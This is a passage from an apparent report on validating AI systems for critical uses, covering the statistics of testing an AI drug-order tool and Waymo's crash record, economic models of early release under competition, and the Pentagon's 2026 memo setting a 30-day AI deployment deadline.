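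Butler and Finelli restricted their conclusion to real-time systems such as flight controls, which process several inputs every second. They calculated that a system with one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, would need 1.3 years of testing, compared with 1.1 million years for a flight control system. The drug-order tool is closer to the system with one input a day. With enough computers, the hospital could run a year's notes through the tool overnight.

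Somebody then has to check the drafts. If a pharmacist needs a minute for each, 30,000 drafts take 500 hours, and 1.1 million take about ten working years. The hospital could have software check them instead, but then it would have to trust the software. Looking back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe the same shift across the field, where faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about whether the tests were set up and checked correctly had become more important. They also reject the fixed numerical limit that other writers had attributed to them, because what testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

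### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three ignores everything the hospital knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, meaning a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who has no opinion at all. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of another *t* hours without a failure at:

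*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of lasting that long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For even odds of a billion hours without a failure, an observer must already have seen the system run for a billion hours without one.

Earlier evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, prior belief counts as *b* clean trials, which are added to the *n* clean trials in the new test, so the 95% bound becomes 3/(*b* + *n*). Suppose the first hospital needs 30,000 clean drafts, and another hospital has used the same version of the tool on very similar notes and found no harmful errors in 20,000 drafts. If the second hospital's notes and checking are good enough for those drafts to count in full, the first needs only 10,000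 clean drafts of its own. Earlier evidence helps much less at the reliability levels of aviation. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but will test for only 1,000 hours, must have believed the odds were nearly even before testing.

Such a strong prior needs a justification, and a developer's good record provides only a weak one. If a method has produced a reliable enough product in all of *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that it will work next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short.

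Proof can justify a stronger prior because it can support the belief that a program has no faults. Suppose the hospital is 90% sure that its guard is perfect and thinks that an imperfect guard would fail on one input in 1,000. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the chance that the guard has such a fault drops from 10% to about 0.6%. If the fault affected only one input in a million, the same tests would barely change the 10% estimate. This reasoning doesn't help with the language model, because it is already known to make mistakes.

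Engineers often choose designs that need less testing. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, advise keeping the number of interacting parts low enough that people can model their failures. When the required reliability is out of reach, Littlewood and Strigini suggest openly relaxing the requirement instead of claiming more than the technical evidence supports.

### Driverless cars

Human drivers kill people often enough that a large fleet of driverless cars might produce relevant evidence about deaths. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

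The least demanding road test of whether self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers assumes that nobody dies during the test. Allowing for deaths, if the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a study would need 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same comparison for injuries would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

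The number of test miles required also depends on the target. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) sets a target fatality rate 50% below that of human drivers, adds a safety factor of two, and arrives at 844 million miles. The human rate also changes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, which would reduce the 275 million miles to about 224 million.

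Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock did their calculation. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars were in about 183 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the 1,024 or so expected of average human drivers. They were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected of human drivers. The count of serious crashes may rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report.

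These results depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo builds it from police records in the counties where it operates, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The benchmark varies widely by city, from 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco to 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

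Waymo's benchmark for human driving includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. This is reasonable for judging whether replacing today's traffic with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries, but a sober driver in a new car might want a harder comparison. Waymo cites an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, that partly provides one. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference. Waymo has no reliable mileage figures for sober drivers, and its benchmark does not adjust for the time of day.

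The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, did its own analysis of Waymo's crashes. Driverless car companies must report even trivial contact to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers reviewed 736 crashes and judged which ones a human driver would probably have had to report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the rate for human drivers at 4.06.

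Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The IIHS result rests on the researchers' judgement, but Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate. For its true rate to be that high, the researchers would have had to overlook more than two-thirds of those crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as an exception, but in Waymo's own figures, which now include 21 million miles there, injury crashes in the city are 84% below the benchmark.

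The reduction is therefore large and fairly well established for injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates. But crash rates leave out some other harms. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) points out that a ride can go badly wrong for a passenger without the car hitting anything.

### What the fleet can show about deaths

Waymo has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for statistical significance. At the 2013 national rate, that distance would involve about three deaths. Waymo's category of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so the published count is consistent with anywhere from zero to about three fatal crashes.

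With no fatal crashes, the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. With three fatal crashes, the bound would be 2.9. The published data are therefore consistent with a fleet far safer than human drivers, but also with one that is more deadly. The comparison is also rough, because the national rate measures deaths rather than fatal crashes and includes motorways and country roads.

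Even a very safe fleet could easily fail a test that requires driving 275 million miles without a death. If Waymo's cars had a death rate 80% below that of human drivers, they would have only a 55% chance of passing.

Other evidence makes a low death rate plausible. Serious injuries have fallen by 95%, and many causes of serious injury also cause deaths. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the simulation could include only crashes that human drivers had already had, and driverless cars may cause other kinds of fatal crashes.

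Tesla has published much less that outsiders can use. Its safety reports have traditionally given the average distance between crashes for cars in which a human driver supervises the software and can take over. These figures measure the driver and the software together, so they can't show how the software would perform alone. Drivers may also use the software mostly on easier roads. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the types of crashes that all driverless operators report, but that method can't show whether an operator crashes more or less often than human drivers.

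### Test cases and real use

Strigini defended the RAND calculation in a mailing-list message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, but noted that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. AI products often change in both respects.

A test predicts failures in use only if its cases resemble those the system will meet in use, in about the same proportions. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one setting to another. Waymo's cities get hardly any snow, so its 271 million miles provide very little evidence about how its cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

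Averages also hide rare cases. If one note in 1,000 concerns chemotherapy for a child, a test of 30,000 notes includes only about 30 of them. Even if the tool gets all 30 right, the upper bound on its error rate for that group is still one in ten. The hospital would need to collect such cases deliberately and report the result separately.

The tool can also change how doctors write their notes. Doctors who know software will read their notes may write less, or leave out details they expect it to find in the record. A test on last year's notes would miss this change. The hospital could instead run the tool alongside normal ordering for a few months, but doctors might still change their habits once its drafts became real orders.

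### Failures that occur together

The rule of three also requires independent trials. Hospital notes are full of templates, copied paragraphs and personal abbreviations. Suppose the 30,000 test notes fall into groups of 20 notes so similar that the model gets either all or none of each group right. The test then contains only 1,500 independent trials, and the bound rises from one in 10,000 to one in 500. Real notes are less uniform than that, but a sample from many doctors and clinics is still more informative than a larger sample from a few.

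Related failures do similar damage when one component checks another. Suppose the model makes a harmful error in one draft in 100, and a second language model checks every draft. In trials, staff plant errors in correct drafts, and the checker misses only one in 50. If it misses the model's own errors at the same rate, the share of drafts with an undetected error is:

1/100 × 1/50 = 1/5,000

The planted errors may be easier for the checker to find than the model's own, because the two models share weaknesses. Suppose the checker misses 30% of the errors that the first model really makes:

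1/100 × 30/100 = 3/1,000, or about 1 in 330

At 1,000 orders a day, the hospital would have three undetected errors a day instead of the one every five days calculated from planted errors. That calculation makes the system look 15 times safer than it is, although the checker is still worth having because it removes 70% of the errors. The hospital can avoid this mistake by testing the checker on the model's real errors, but pharmacists would have to review about 10,000 drafts to collect 100 of them.

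### What updates do to old evidence

Test results apply only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini note that a faulty repair can make a program worse by any amount, so engineers can't assume that a repaired program is at least as reliable as before. Likewise, they can't assume that an updated AI model is at least as reliable as the previous version.

Suppose the hospital has seen 300,000 drafts without a harmful error, which supports an upper limit of one in 100,000 on the error rate. The developer then updates the model. The hospital thinks the update is probably fine but sees a 1% chance that it causes a harmful error in one draft in 100. That possibility alone adds one in 10,000 to the expected error rate, which is ten times the old limit. A longer error-free record for the old version would not reduce this added risk.

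A short test can largely rule out a fault that affects one draft in 100. If 300 drafts from the new version are clean, the chance that the fault exists falls from 1% to about 0.05%, and the expected error rate it adds falls to about one in 200,000. But a fault that affects one draft in 10,000 would probably go unnoticed in that test, and ruling it out would take another 30,000 clean drafts. If the hospital receives an update every three months, no version will process more than about 90,000 orders. If the hospital also disregards evidence from earlier versions, it could never show an error rate below one in 30,000, and it would reach that point only as the version was being retired.

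The hospital could ask the developer to keep one version available for longer, or accept updates less often. Either choice may leave it using a model that makes more errors than a newer one or has a known security flaw. The guard can also help, since a model with a looser limit needs a much shorter test after each update.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases in its main comparison. It argues that researchers have long grouped several manufacturers when evaluating technologies such as automatic emergency braking, and that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown. It uses a separate safety review to approve each release. The combined figures are good evidence that Waymo's service has reduced injuries so far, but they would be slow to show that the latest release was worse than the one before.

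Waymo could check individual releases for some kinds of harm. Quartz (2026) reported a total of more than 220 million miles through March, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million miles in three months. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had nearly 190 injury crashes over that distance, so a serious deterioration should be clearly visible. But 50 million miles is less than a fifth of the distance required by Kalra and Paddock's easiest test for deaths.

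## Economic models of early release under competition

A vendor that spends a month checking 30,000 drafts before release may lose customers to a rival that skips the check. Economists have modelled this choice to find out when competition makes firms release too early, and whether it can also make them wait too long. Their answers differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn that a product is dangerous and whether withdrawing it stops the harm.

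### One firm deciding when to release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models release decisions over two periods. Suppose a single vendor has a drug-order tool ready at the start, and the tool is unsafe with probability λ. The vendor can release it now, or test it during the first period and then decide whether to release it. A safe tool earns the vendor 1 in each period on the market, and all other amounts are multiples of that profit. An unsafe tool causes a disaster in the period of its release, with harm to society worth *D*, of which the vendor pays *L* in liability. The vendor then withdraws the tool, which ends the harm.

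The test catches an unsafe tool with probability β and never rejects a safe one. The weight δ is how much the second period counts relative to the first. If the vendor releases at once, it can expect to earn:

(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λ*L*

If it tests first and releases only a tool that passes, it can expect:

δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)*L*]

Immediate release earns an extra period's profit if the tool is safe, and shows for certain whether it is. Waiting avoids the liability for every unsafe tool that the test catches. When both options are profitable, the vendor does better to release at once if:

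λ < 1 / (1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]*L*)

With a liability of 4, a perfect test and equally weighted periods, a vendor releases early if it puts the chance of danger below a threshold of 20%. A vendor that puts the chance at 22% expects to earn 0.68 by releasing and 0.78 by waiting, so it waits. If the test catches only three in four unsafe tools, the threshold rises to 25% and the same vendor releases at once. A worse test makes early release more attractive because the vendor learns less by waiting.

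Above that threshold, if λ is below 1/(1 + (1 − β)*L*), which is 50% with the weaker test, the vendor waits for the test and releases the tool if it passes. If λ is higher, the vendor never releases. If the test catches less than δ/(1 + δ) of unsafe tools, which is half here, the vendor skips the test. It then releases at once if λ is below (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + *L*), or one in three, and otherwise drops the product.

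Society's calculation has the same form, but a safe tool also benefits its users by an amount *C*, and an unsafe one costs the full *D*. The vendor's thresholds match society's when:

*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*)

The vendor receives 1 of the total benefit of 1 + *C*, so it should bear the same fraction of the harm. If users gain as much as the vendor does and a disaster costs 8, the right liability is 4. If a court made the vendor pay all 8, the vendor's threshold would fall to 11%, and it would hold back tools that society would want released immediately.

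### Two firms racing

Now suppose a second vendor has a similar tool. If both sell at the same time, they split the market, profits and liabilities equally. If only one releases in the first period and its tool proves safe, it keeps a share *k* of the market, which is more than half, when the other enters. Choi and colleagues attribute this first-mover advantage partly to data from early users and partly to the cost of switching. For example, a hospital that has trained 1,000 doctors on one tool will be reluctant to replace it.

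The last quantity, ρ, measures how closely the safety of the two tools is linked. At 0 they are independent, and at 1 either both are safe or neither is. For two tools built on the same foundation model, ρ would probably be nearer to 1.

Take the vendor that puts the danger at 22%, with a liability of 4, a perfect test, equally weighted periods and ρ = 1. Suppose that a first mover keeps 70% of the market. Each vendor's expected profit is then:

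- both wait: 0.78 × 1/2 = 0.39
- both release: 1/2 × (0.78 × 2 − 0.22 × 4) = 0.34
- release alone: 0.78 × (1 + 0.7) − 0.22 × 4 = 0.446
- wait while the rival releases: 0.78 × 0.3 = 0.234

If its rival waits, a developer earns 0.446 by releasing and 0.39 by waiting. If the rival releases, it earns 0.34 by releasing and 0.234 by waiting. Both therefore release and earn 0.34 each, less than the 0.39 each would have earned if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. The chance of a disaster is then 22%, whereas it would have been zero if both had waited and the test were perfect.

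The liability in this example would give a single vendor the right incentives. If users gain as much as the vendors and a disaster costs 8, society gets 1.36 when both vendors release and 1.56 when both wait. So a liability rule that works for one vendor can fail when a second enters.

If the first mover keeps only 60% of the market, a vendor that releases alone earns 0.368 and the one left behind earns 0.312. Each vendor then does best by copying the other. Both wait and earn 0.39 if each expects the other to wait, but both release and earn 0.34 if each expects a release. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race driven by fear of missing out. A credible promise to wait would prevent this race, whereas with a 70% share each vendor would gain by breaking its promise.

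In this example, both vendors are sure to release once the first mover's share exceeds about 63%, and a race driven by fear is possible above about 56%. If the safety of the two tools were independent, the first threshold would rise to 66%. A head start is worth most when the rival will also have a safe product to sell, which is more likely when the products are similar.

Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and wider access to computing power for academics. These measures would reduce first-mover advantages and make products less alike. They think direct regulation may be justified where governments can't change the market this way. Higher liability could also prevent early release. In the example, raising it from 4 to 5 makes both vendors wait, but it would also make a vendor without rivals wait when the chance of danger is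 between 17% and 20%, even though society would gain from release.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

Competition can also delay a worthwhile release. Suppose that the chance of danger is 28%, the test catches three in four unsafe tools, a first mover keeps 60% of the market, and everything else is as before. Each vendor earns 0.115 if both wait and 0.16 if both release. But a vendor that releases alone earns only 0.032, while its rival earns 0.288.

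The vendor that releases first bears the whole liability if the tool is unsafe. Its rival watches, learns for certain whether its own tool is safe, and still gets 40% of the market. Each vendor is better off waiting, whatever the other does, so neither releases.

Waiting is worse for society here because the tests are poor. Each vendor may miss a danger that the other's test catches, so if the tools are unsafe, there is a 44% chance that at least one goes on sale in the second period. With the same gains to users and a disaster cost of 8, society gets 0.64 from early release and 0.46 from waiting. If the disaster cost were more than about 9, society would benefit from the vendors' hesitation and prefer both to wait.

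Choi and colleagues find that, when the liability and the weight on the second period are both set to 1, the main problem changes from a race to too little early release as the chance of danger rises. If the chance rises far enough, no firm would release early, with or without competition. A larger first-mover advantage makes a race more likely to be the main problem. In most cases, similarity between products worsens whichever problem is present, because it raises the value of both a head start and watching a rival.

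These results assume that withdrawing the product prevents further harm. The hospital can switch the tool off before it poisons anyone else, even if patients already poisoned don't recover. If it couldn't, the lessons from the first period would come too late to be useful.

### Races with a final disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI, where a disaster can't be undone. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *m*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

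The teams also differ from Choi and colleagues' firms in how they regard each other. A number *e*, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of:

*s* = *m*/(*en*), or 1 if this is greater than 1

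With *m* = 2 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams take every precaution and there is no disaster. Five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 20%.

More information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same parameter values, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33% if each team knows its own capability, and to 42% if each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to move faster. A leader that knows its rival is close behind drops most of its precautions to stay ahead. This is in tension with the usual advice that competitors should be more open, although Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

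The model has no testing and no second period, and it assumes that developers move faster by taking less care and that only the winner matters. Those assumptions may suit a race to build one decisive technology, but they fit AI medical scribes poorly because several vendors can survive and a hospital can stop using a bad product.

### How society learns about harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their model, society learns about the risk over time. They find that adoption should be gradual and usually convex, meaning slow at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Faster improvement puts more of the possible benefit and damage in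 the future, so there is more to gain by learning about the risk first.

Firms adopt too much AI when they don't bear all the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying the same rule to every sector helps but generally isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarises their tentative recommendation as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

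Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that waiting alone may not reveal a technology's harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume what Gans calls lab learning, in which researchers can discover harm without anyone adopting the technology. If harm appears only when the technology is used, delaying adoption also delays the discovery of harm.

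In Gans's model, a planner decides how much of the population should use AI in each of two periods. Each period of full use brings a benefit *b*, and harmful AI also does damage *d*, which is greater than *b*. With learning by doing, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the population using the AI. If the planner can withdraw it, full adoption is worthwhile when the chance of harm, λ, is below:

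(1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*)

Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoff formula gives a plus. With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and equally weighted periods, the threshold is 40%; without learning, it would be 25%. The table uses the same values to show how many people should use the AI in the first period, for an optimistic and a pessimistic planner.

| How the planner learns | Can AI be withdrawn? | Chance of harm 20% | Chance of harm 28% |
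|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Either | Everyone | Nobody |
| By use | Yes | Everyone | Everyone |
| By use | No | 67% | 43% |
| By perfect lab tests | Yes | Everyone | Nobody |
| By perfect lab tests | No | Nobody | Nobody |

A planner who thinks harm is 28% likely should give the AI to everyone, to 43% of people or to nobody, depending on two assumptions unrelated to how dangerous the AI is. Irreversibility makes the optimist more cautious, but the pessimist still wants a partial release, because some experience with the AI is the only way to learn whether to release it more widely.

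Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use. Gans accepts that lab learning works for drugs, medical treatments and physical products, which weakens the argument for learning through real use in many critical applications. A hospital can safely test an AI system on old notes and count its dosing errors, but this can't show whether doctors will stop reading the system's drafts after six months.

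The learning-by-doing argument for general release also relies heavily on the assumption that discovery depends on the share of the population using the AI. If a trial in ten hospitals would reveal the problem, the other hospitals gain nothing by adopting the AI early, and learning by doing supports a trial rather than a general release. It supports general release only for harms that appear at scale, such as a rare error or a change in how a whole profession works.

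### Developers who expect less harm

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, let the developer choose the size of the trial. They assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that others can't observe their exact beliefs. Under these assumptions, liability no longer reliably leads to good decisions. In the earlier example, a liability of 4 makes a vendor wait if it thinks the chance of danger is 22%, but a vendor that thinks the chance is 10% releases anyway because it doesn't expect to pay.

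A regulator could charge optimistic developers more, but it would first have to identify them, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to get a lower charge. A cap on liability makes the problem worse, because a firm ignores any damages beyond what it could pay.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend approval in two stages instead. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it limits the number of users, watches the trial, and then decides whether to approve or withdraw the product. Without the limit, a developer would run too large a trial, because it ignores most of the harm to other people and expects less harm in the first place. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a firm voluntarily running a limited trial.

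In this model, the trial serves no purpose if nobody can withdraw the product later. The regulator should then allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest.

The case for approval depends on the regulator being right. Guerreiro and colleagues measure society's welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so they treat a developer who disagrees as mistaken. An overly pessimistic regulator would keep out good products. Their conclusion has also changed. In an earlier version, they found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient, but that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap.

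### What waiting costs

The strongest case for early release comes from driverless cars, because human drivers kill so many people. Kalra and Groves (2017), in the RAND study *The Enemy of Good*, compared selling driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They tried many assumptions about how quickly the cars would improve and spread. Early release saved more lives over the long run under all of them, and in many cases it saved over half a million more.

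A simplified example shows where such large numbers come from. Suppose that 40,000 people a year die on the roads and that driverless cars could do half the driving. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save 2,000 lives a year. If experience on the road makes them 90% safer after ten years, they would then save 18,000 a year. Now suppose that nobody sells driverless cars until they are 90% safer, and that engineers need 20 years to get there without road experience. Waiting would lead to 20,000 more deaths in the first decade and 180,000 more in the second.

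Deaths caused by driverless cars are widely reported, but nobody can identify the people who die because a safer car was not yet on sale. Regulators and companies may therefore give the deaths from waiting too little weight. Some evidence can also be gathered only after release. Waymo, for example, could establish its good record on injuries only by putting its cars on the road before anyone could show that they caused fewer deaths. In an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argues more generally that the only way to address AI's risks properly is "to ship product and learn".

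The weakest point in the argument for releasing self-driving cars early is the assumption that they are 10% safer than human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's reasoning, it would take more than 40 billion miles of driving to show a 10% reduction in deaths. A regulator that approves cars it believes are 10% safer will sometimes approve cars that are more dangerous than human drivers. Overestimates and underestimates of safety might cancel out, but not if the cars that reach the market come mainly from the most optimistic companies.

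It is also unclear how widely companies must release driverless cars to learn how to improve them. Waymo built its good record while expanding city by city, without first selling cars nationwide that were only slightly better than human drivers. That record strengthens the case for faster expansion in similar cities, where delay would mean injuries that the cars could probably have prevented. It doesn't strengthen the case for companies without such a record. A serious early crash could also turn the public against all driverless cars and cause the delay that early release was meant to avoid.

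Some harms appear only after a technology has been in use for a long time. In Business & Finance, Gans argued that fears about AI should rest on more than speculation, but he also recalled the inventions of Thomas Midgley. Midgley's leaded petrol improved engines but poisoned people, and his Freon made refrigeration practical but damaged the ozone layer. Governments eventually banned both. Society did learn by doing, but banning leaded petrol couldn't undo people's earlier exposure to lead.

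The length of the delay matters too. Kalra and Groves compared policies whose effects run over decades. A trial of 30,000 drafts delays the drug-order tool's saving in doctors' time by only about a month. To justify skipping it, the vendor would have to show that a month of faster ordering was worth the risk of wrong doses.

### People playing race games

The models assume that firms calculate their best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round.

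Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, which applied only if the player won or tied. A player who always chose unsafe development faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers preregistered the predictions that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction, and players often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90%.

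Looking for other patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han found that a rival's unsafe move in the previous round nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe next. After a round in which both played safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe, and those behind were more likely to. The effect of being ahead or behind was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it did not hold for players who had just made an unsafe move themselves.

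The response to a rival's move resembles the race driven by fear of missing out, in which each firm copies what it expects the other to do. But every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increases risk-taking. Players also risked only their own winnings, and people might be more or less careful when a stranger's life is at stake.

Role-playing games are closer to real decisions but harder to interpret. In Intelligence Rising, which academics have been developing since 2019, players act as company executives and government leaders. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers reported that technology firms usually end up racing each other, and that the firms stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. Players may race partly because they expect a game about an AI race to involve one.

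### Buyers, managers and people outside the market

These models barely represent hospitals. In Choi and colleagues' model, the split of customers between vendors depends on who released first, and customers never ask for test results. If hospitals could compare the evidence and refused untested tools, an early release would win few customers and the first-mover advantage would shrink. Hospitals that can't see the evidence may choose by price and release date, which encourages vendors to race to release.

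A buyer can also prevent harm after release by monitoring the tool's performance. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh study whether the developer or the operator of an AI system should be liable for its false output. They find that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system, and that the best arrangement may change as the technology develops.

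The models also treat each firm as a single person who receives the profits and pays the damages. A product manager may earn a promotion for launching the order tool this year and leave the company before anyone sues. If the manager counts only a quarter of a liability of 4, the threshold for immediate release rises from 20% to 50%. A safety engineer who would take the blame for a disaster but get no credit for a launch has the opposite bias, so the result depends on which of them decides.

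The models add everyone's gains and losses together, so an hour saved for a doctor can offset part of a patient's injury. Neither the patient nor a pedestrian in front of a driverless car chose the technology. Some critical applications also have no market in the usual sense. Someone who loses their benefits because of an agency's software can't switch to another agency, and the agency may lose no revenue when the software is wrong.

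## What firms and governments say about the pressure to deploy

Economic models can show when competition would push a firm into early release, but not whether the people in charge feel that pressure or give in to it. The best evidence comes from the orders and policies they sign, because these commit an organisation to a course of action. Insiders can describe what happened in practice, though most speak anonymously and some have quarrelled with their employer. Surveys reach many more people, but they rely on managers' judgement of their own motives.

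### The Pentagon's 30-day deadline

In a strategy memo of 9 January, the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, told its AI office to make arrangements with suppliers so that it can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Deployment within that time will be a primary criterion for choosing which models to buy.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, wants monthly reports on how fast seven priority projects put AI into use. One project is to develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A new Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

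Hegseth tells the department to eliminate "blockers", which seem to include test and evaluation. The wording could also mean that blockers hold up testing, but the sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the first reading.

The memo's most quoted claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth doesn't define "alignment", which AI researchers use for whether a system does what people intend, but managers also use for agreement between offices. He doesn't estimate either risk.

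The reasoning behind the claim is that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and that models improve so quickly that nobody should be fighting with one that is months or years old. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, adds that the department has used too little AI in the past. This argument has some force because a newer model may well make fewer errors than the one it replaces, and slow approval would then keep soldiers using the worse one.

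The difficulty is that Hegseth set one deadline for every use. The same memo covers GenAI.mil, which gives chatbots to three million military and civilian staff, and software that helps choose targets. If testers checked 500 target-selection cases a day for the whole month and found no errors, they could rule out only error rates above about one in 5,000. They would then have no time left to install the model, and would have to start again when the next model came out.

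A critic in Inkstick, a security policy magazine, objects that the department now measures success by adoption rate rather than reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also orders measures of "mission impact" and wants feedback from operators within days. But he doesn't ask anyone in the memo to report error rates, and he makes future funding depend mainly on usage and impact.

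The memo is unusually direct evidence of motive, since officials rarely put in writing that they accept more risk because they are in a race. Some of it is meant to spur on a bureaucracy that Hegseth considers too slow, but subordinates have treated it as an order. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites the memo as one of its authorities, and the Air Force secretary expects every leader to "dismantle barriers".

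### Objections to the memo

*Governance as a "Blocker"*, an article from George Washington University's law school, accuses the department of treating oversight and speed as zero-sum. Testing and security approval used to be the baseline, but under the memo officials can negotiate them away. The article also criticises a requirement that AI contracts permit "any lawful use", because it shifts the job of managing risk from the supplier to the government. Retirements, buyouts and job cuts have reduced the contracting staff who would have to do it.

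Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at the same university, pointed out another gap to WashingtonExec (2026), a trade publication. The memo lets the board waive requirements but doesn't mention compensating controls (other protections that make up for the one removed), so the board doesn't have to ask for any. For example, a hospital that stopped having pharmacists check drug orders could add another safeguard.

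Heidy Khlaaf had warned about this kind of reasoning nine months earlier. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and was previously a systems safety engineer at OpenAI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that before anyone can call a system safe, a society has to decide how much risk it will accept.

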